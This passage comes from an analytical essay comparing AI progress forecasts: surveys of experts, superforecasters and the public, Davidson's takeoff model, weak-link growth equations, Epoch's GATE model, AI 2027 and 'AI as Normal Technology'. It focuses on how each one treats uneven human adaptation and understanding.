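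Fifty-six years is also far longer than some forecasters' direct estimates of the delay. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will last less than three years and a 50% chance that it will last less than ten. He reasons that personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most of the jobs in which they were invaluable, and that AI has so far spread faster. The last jobs could take much longer, but his gap covers the period in which most workers would feel the change.

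The gap also shrank by about 35 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which counts against the explanation, because no hospital, court or school system became that much quicker to adapt in those months. More likely, researchers have only a vague idea of what will happen in the next century, so small changes in mood or wording move their answers by decades. AI Impacts could test this by asking the same people when machines will be able to do a particular occupation and when machines will mostly be doing it.

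### Experts, superforecasters and the public

FRI puts the same questions to different groups, so their forecasts can be compared without differences in definition. It did not publish the public's forecast of an AGI date in the 2026 survey, but it asked experts, superforecasters and the public about METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Experts expected a model to succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037.

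The groups' near-term forecasts were similar. Experts' median forecast for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, compared with 3.5 among superforecasters and three among the public. The longest when the survey began was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of three hours and six minutes. This exceeded the public's median forecast in less than three weeks and was only about 20 minutes short of the other two.

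The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts, according to Portfolio. Experts thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The public also changed its mind less. FRI asked panelists in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The scale had ten levels, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

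This could mean that the public has a lower comprehension limit and has begun to lose track, since people who follow a technology less closely would be slower to notice that it had sped up. But they might also distrust news about AI, or think that society will change little however capable the models become. People who understand a technology equally well can still make different forecasts about it.

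Earlier surveys found the opposite pattern. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked AI and robotics experts, and readers of an online article about a poker-playing program, when HLMI would arrive. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) gives the non-experts' median as 2039, much earlier than the experts'. If a later date meant a poorer understanding of AI, Walsh's experts would have understood it less well than people who had just read about it. The readers had chosen an article about an AI success, so they were probably more excited about AI than FRI's public sample.

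Whether experts or superforecasters expect faster progress also varies. Superforecasters gave the earlier dates in FRI's 2026 survey, but in a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they gave only an 8% chance that the progress made between 2018 and 2024 would soon be compressed into two years, compared with 20% among experts in AI forecasting. People within one group can disagree even more. In 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. OpenAI has since claimed to have solved one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

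People with similar abilities can reach different views because they have different information. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Company researchers can see unreleased models and may know things that academics don't. They have also chosen to work for companies that expect rapid progress, and many own shares in them. None of this shows that a professor would be less able to keep up with change than an OpenAI engineer if both had the same data.

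Revisions to forecasts are better evidence of how well people understand AI progress than disagreements between forecasters are. A forecaster who has considered everything she knows can't predict which way she will next change her mind, because if she could, she would change it now. Over many surveys, her dates should move earlier about as often as later. The AI Impacts date for HLMI has moved earlier every time, including by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that researchers as a group repeatedly underestimated progress in their own field. But there have been only four surveys, of different people, and one surprise, the success of ChatGPT, may account for most of the movement. A longer record of the same people's forecasts, scored against what happened, could show whether the public's errors are growing faster than the experts'.

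## How forecasting models handle uneven adaptation

Someone who builds a forecasting model has to write down each step from more powerful computers to a changed society, while a survey respondent can name a year without explaining it. Readers can therefore see which differences between people, firms and countries the model includes. The best-known models of AI progress describe differences between tasks in detail, but mostly treat the people who have to adapt as identical.

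### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. He called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as driverless cars, might account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already have transformed society.

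Davidson's model tracks "effective compute", the computing power used to train the largest AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. He guessed that AI would need 10,000 times as much of it to do every cognitive task as to do a fifth of them, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was possible. Growing human investment alone would raise effective compute about threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase would take roughly eight years. But AI would speed this up by helping to design chips and algorithms and by enlarging the economy that pays for them. Davidson's team ran the full model 10,000 times with different assumptions. The median time between AI being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks and all of them was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results lay between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

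The model's definition of what AI can "readily" do leaves out much of the adaptation. AI can readily do a task if organisations would profit from changing their software and routines to use it, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. A hospital that could reorganise in a year but takes ten therefore doesn't delay the milestone. The model also has no lag between developing AI and deploying it, and workers whose tasks AI takes over move to other tasks at once.

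Davidson acknowledged these simplifications. He distinguished the takeoff in AI's capabilities, whose timing the model estimates, from the takeoff in its impact, which he generally expected to be slower because of human caution. He expected shorter delays in AI research and chip production, which don't deal directly with the public. His own forecast, adjusted for what the model leaves out, had a median of three years but a 10% chance of more than 20. He also thought that AI well above human level might eliminate the delays. Hospitals that had put off reorganising for years would then face the accumulated changes all at once, and might lose track soon after the researchers did.

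In the model, the world "wakes up" to AI's potential at a single point, when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, and investment then starts to grow faster. In reality, a chip company, a finance ministry and a village school are unlikely to recognize that potential in the same year.

### Weak links

To calculate how partial automation affects output, Davidson used a type of equation that many economists use to argue that AI's effects will be slow. Production requires many tasks, and doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. If *n* tasks matter equally and *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done, total output is

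*Y* = [(*Y*₁^*ρ* + … + *Y*ₙ^*ρ*)/*n*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

The equation resembles the one Demirer and colleagues used for software, but *σ* now measures how easily one task can replace another. If *σ* is below 1, the tasks complement one another, and those that improve least limit the gains from the rest.

Suppose an economy has four tasks, people do one unit of each, and *σ* is 0.5. Total output is 1. If AI raises the output of three tasks tenfold, the total rises only to 3.1, and even unlimited output of those three would raise it only to 4. With the three tasks at ten units each, doubling the fourth would raise the total to 5. The fourth task also becomes relatively expensive, and its share of all spending rises from a quarter to 77% when the other three improve tenfold. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who used it to explain the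 rising cost of services such as live music.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2019 study. They concluded that bottlenecks could restrain growth for a long time, but growth could explode if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas. They took the speed of automation as given and assumed that machines and people never got better at any particular task.

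In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) let both machines and people improve at their tasks, and tried to measure how fast each has improved in American industry. They used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks each industry had automated and when, a measurement they called "heroic". By these figures, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth since then, or 57% if tasks are much harder to substitute for one another than Jones and Tonetti think.

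Their forecasts depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If they keep improving at the pace typical of American business, average income in 2060 will be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth will approach 10% a year by 2040. In that case income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that the model no longer applies.

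In the slower case, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or permanently leave 3% to people. During that time, people couldn't tell from growth figures which future to prepare for, even though nothing around them was changing unusually fast.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each takes these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Charles Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it predicts earlier automation than Jones does. The equation shows how much the last few tasks matter, but forecasters have to supply the date when machines will be able to do them.

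### What happens to the workers

The equation also contains an implicit assumption about how people adapt. Suppose AI can do unlimited amounts of a share *x* of all tasks. If nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *x*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)), the formula Jones and Tonetti use for their simplest example. Davidson's corresponding upper limit adds 1 to the exponent because he assumes that all the workers AI replaces move to the remaining tasks.

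The table gives the increase when AI takes over a third of the tasks in an economy where people previously did everything. Jones and Tonetti use a *σ* of 0.3, while Davidson's best guess is equivalent to 0.67.

| What replaced workers do | Output if *σ* = 0.3 | Output if *σ* = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop working | 1.19 times as high | 2.25 times as high |
| Move to the remaining tasks | 1.78 times as high | 3.38 times as high |

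Whether replaced workers move to other tasks affects output more as automation spreads. With AI doing 95% of tasks and *σ* at 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if the replaced workers stop working and 72-fold if they all move to the remaining 5%. The 72-fold increase requires almost everyone to learn a new job. Some people would take longer than others and some would never manage it, but neither formula includes retraining time.

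*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) distinguishes this kind of one-off rise in output from a lasting increase in the growth rate, and argues that the one-off rise could be very large despite strong bottlenecks. The distinction might not matter to people living through a 72-fold rise, especially if it took only a few years.

Weak links may also hold back the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that large gains require machines to take over the vast majority of tasks, whereas an attacker may need to break only one link, such as the financial system. The villagers in the earlier example could lose their savings to an AI-assisted attack decades before AI makes them richer.

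### One planner for the whole world

Epoch AI's researchers combined the two approaches in *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025), which anyone can run on a website with their own assumptions. In the model, investment in chips and research produces more capable AI, which takes over tasks. The resulting growth pays for further investment.

Tasks in GATE differ only in complexity. AI takes over no new tasks until effective compute reaches a certain level. After that, every tenfold increase adds the same share of tasks until AI can do them all. Suppose AI already does 10% of tasks, begins to take over more at 10³² computing operations and can do everything at 10³⁶. At 10³⁴ it can do 55%. The computing power not used for training determines how many "digital workers" are available for each task.

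In the model, a single imaginary planner decides how much the world consumes, how much it invests in chips, other equipment and research, and which tasks people do, to maximise the welfare of one "representative household". Economists often use such a planner to avoid guessing how firms will compete. But a model with one planner and one household cannot show rich countries adapting before poor ones, or a large firm before its small suppliers.

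Epoch's researchers modelled two extreme versions of the labour market. In the default version, workers move instantly to tasks that AI cannot yet do. In the other, each person is born able to do only one task and never works again once AI takes over that task. The researchers acknowledge that real workers need time to retrain, look for jobs and perhaps move house, and they hope to add intermediate cases. They note that they also left out the bottleneck created by laws that reserve some jobs, such as judge, for people.

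An optional feature makes the planner uncertain about how far AI will improve. The planner starts with several possible futures, in some of which AI stops improving after taking over, say, 40% or 70% of tasks. Once AI passes 40%, the planner rules out the future in which it stops there. The planner always sees exactly how many tasks AI can do and immediately draws the right conclusion. Until the uncertainty is resolved, it can make the planner invest more cautiously and so delay automation. Because one planner learns for everybody, the model can't represent the AI researcher and the hospital managers holding different views.

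### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander and three other forecasters. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. Its systems surpass the best human programmers in early 2027 and become superintelligent within about a year.

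The forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need for each further step, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work. If a step would take people four years and AI makes research five times as fast, it takes about ten months. The next step might take people 20 years, but it would also take about ten months if AI had by then made research 25 times as fast. Both estimates are matters of judgement, and small changes in either can move the date by years.

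*AI 2027* describes uneven understanding in more detail than the mathematical models do. In its story, the public uses weaker systems than the company OpenBrain has, and most people don't know how far OpenBrain's research has advanced. By the middle of 2027, most of OpenBrain's own researchers can no longer contribute much. They wake each morning to about a week's worth of new progress and work long shifts to keep up. As in the earlier example of the AI researcher, the people closest to the technology struggle first. But this struggle is part of the narrative and plays no role in the calculations, so the forecast dates would be the same even if the researchers understood everything perfectly.

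At the end of 2025, the group replaced its first calculations with a more unified model, in which AI takes over programming and then "research taste", meaning judgement about which experiments are worth running. The forecasters use differences in taste between human researchers as a scale for AI's progress. The model therefore accounts for how people differ in something close to understanding, but it doesn't estimate which of those researchers could still follow the results.

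The group's 2026 forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no laws, boycotts or deliberate caution slowing AI development. They can help a government decide how soon it might need safeguards, but they are less useful as predictions of what will happen, because people are already slowing some projects, for example through local opposition to American data centres. The assumption also rules out Jedlička's social singularity, in which fear of AI changes its course before a superintelligence exists.

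Kokotajlo's record shows that the same forecaster can predict AI's technical progress much better than its social effects. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call its technical predictions eerily accurate but say that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded in a discussion with one of them.

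### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known alternative to *AI 2027* in the same month, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute called *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The essay divides technological change into four parts. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption grows, and it may require new laws, customs and ways of organising work.

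In slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan illustrated the sequence with software. Language models led to AI code editors, which let individuals create simple apps for themselves, and society might eventually adapt to extremely personalised software. He and Kapoor expect each stage to have its own speed limit and the full transformation to take decades. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, they think adoption, rather than innovation, sets the pace of change. Factory electrification is one of their main precedents.

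They also cited early evidence that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Uses in which mistakes can cause serious harm had spread especially slowly. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that hardly anyone used reasoning models until almost a year after they became available. Use rose sharply when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, so people no longer had to learn when to use the better models.

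The essay allows for more kinds of difference than the mathematical models. It considers the time individuals take to learn, the structures of organisations, and changes that require many parties to act together. American air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. But the essay has no equations, so readers can't use it to estimate how many years any of these delays would add or which organisations would adapt first.

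Several critics accept that AI's effects may be gradual at first but reject the conclusion. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, argues that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Lab vs. Life*, by Second Thoughts, examines the claim that each advance in AI must wait until the previous one has been widely deployed and developers have learned from its use. One counterargument is that AI that became extremely good at programming might acquire general skills that let it improve in other areas without much feedback. If so, slow adoption in places like hospitals would not slow AI development in laboratories.

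In a reply to the essay, Scott Alexander was surprised that it barely discussed recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that most obstacles to using AI are outside the technology itself, so a better design would not remove them. An AI system that improved its own code a thousandfold would still need a hospital's permission to treat patients. Like More's argument for a gradual surge, their argument holds for products that people choose to buy but not for attacks or a loss of control.

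They also denied that "normal" means predictable. Nobody could have predicted the effects of automobiles and social media from the technology alone, and AI companions had already surprised most observers. Even if AI capabilities stopped improving, they wrote, AI's social effects in three to five years would be "anyone's guess". They compared themselves to someone at the start of the industrial revolution, who could have thought usefully about an industrial society but not about computers.

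Slow diffusion therefore doesn't guarantee foresight, so they recommend resilience, which means preparing institutions to respond quickly to unforeseen effects. A school that can change its exams within a month needs less foresight than one that takes three years. Two institutions with the same understanding of AI could then have different threshold dates, because the slower one has to look further ahead.

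### Is understanding in any of the models?

None of these models calculates what happens when people have different limits on what they can understand. The differences they include are mainly in task difficulty, machine costs and research funding. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss law, learning and organisation, but without a quantitative model.

Some of the models include a number that could represent human adaptation. In their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at the tasks they still do by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose "via introspection". The same rate applies to everyone and measures how much people produce, so a nurse could become 0.5% more productive every year while understanding less and less of the equipment around her.

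*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) comes closer, with a model of how AI changes individual jobs. Passing work between people and AI takes time, partly because some knowledge is hard to put into words. Suppose a report takes seven one-hour steps, AI can do three of them almost instantly, and each handover takes half an hour of explaining or checking. If AI does the second, fourth and sixth steps, the work changes hands six times, and the handovers use up the three hours saved. If the three steps are consecutive, there are only two handovers and the person saves two hours. AI that can do the same number of steps in two jobs may therefore transform one and barely affect the other.

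The same model could represent a difference in what two workers understand by assuming that one needs ten minutes to explain and check a step and the other needs an hour. But it would still include that understanding only as time spent explaining and checking. A worker who accepts the AI's work without checking it spends none of that time, so she appears more productive, even if she no longer knows what she is approving.

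The weak-link equation has the same problem. Suppose the fourth task in the earlier example, which holds total output down to 3.1, is reviewing what the other three produce. If the firm stops requiring review, the equation covers only the other three tasks and output jumps to 10. A forecaster would record rapid progress, but output would have risen because the firm gave up trying to understand its own work. The software company that doubled its output did this to some extent. Poor understanding can therefore speed up measured growth as well as delay it, so forecasters can't account for it just by adding a few years to their dates.

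Leaving out these differences does little harm to forecasts of when AI could do every task, but it means the models can't estimate how long a hospital or a school board will be able to plan. To do that, a forecaster would need to estimate how fast relevant changes reach each type of institution and how fast its staff can learn to predict them. Adoption surveys provide part of the first estimate. There is almost no data for the second, though tests like the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose could begin to supply some.

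### What happened to the forecasts in 2026

By November 2026, the laboratories looked more like the fast forecasts, while most of the economy looked more like the slow ones. METR's assessment of Anthropic pointed to an acceleration partly caused by AI. The AI Futures Project had pushed back its dates for automated programming at the end of 2025, then moved them earlier in spring 2026.

Most executives still reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms. The gap between code written and software released was consistent with the bottleneck argument.

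Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to run ahead of their effects for decades. Davidson also expected a lag, but thought it might end abruptly once AI became much more capable than people. Both views predict the same thing for the early years, so the lag seen to date doesn't show which is right. It would become easier to tell if organisations began to change faster as AI improved, for example if hospitals that took five years to absorb one generation of AI absorbed the next in one year. The adoption surveys don't measure whether organisations are speeding up in this way.

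In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That now looks doubtful, although Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining. The essay's main argument still stands because it concerns what happens outside the laboratories. That focus also makes the argument hard to test, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it.

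Jones and Tonetti's forecasts have also changed. In the March version of their paper, growth in the fastest case was just under 10% in 2040. By July, according to Bayesian Investor, the fastest case reached 13%, though that version may have used different assumptions. The paper is still a preliminary draft.

Narayanan and Kapoor told supporters of *AI 2027* that the world in 2027 would look much like the world in 2025. Their prediction will probably be right for most of the firms that American officials survey, but it is already wrong for the Anthropic employees who say AI has made them many times as productive.

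| Model or scenario | What drives change | What can vary | What is the same for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Investment and AI research raise effective compute | Difficulty of tasks, research and the wider economy | The date the world "wakes up"; no delay in deployment |
| *GATE* | A planner invests in AI, which takes over tasks | Complexity of tasks, two extremes of worker mobility | One planner, one household, one set of beliefs |
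| *AI 2027* and its updates | AI speeds up AI research | Companies, countries and research skills; public understanding only in the story | Progress as fast as technically feasible in the 2026 forecasts |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Products spread and institutions adapt | Users, organisations, industries and laws, in words only | No numerical model |
| Jones and Tonetti | Machines take over tasks from people | Tasks and how well machines do them | People's rate of improvement in the forecasts |
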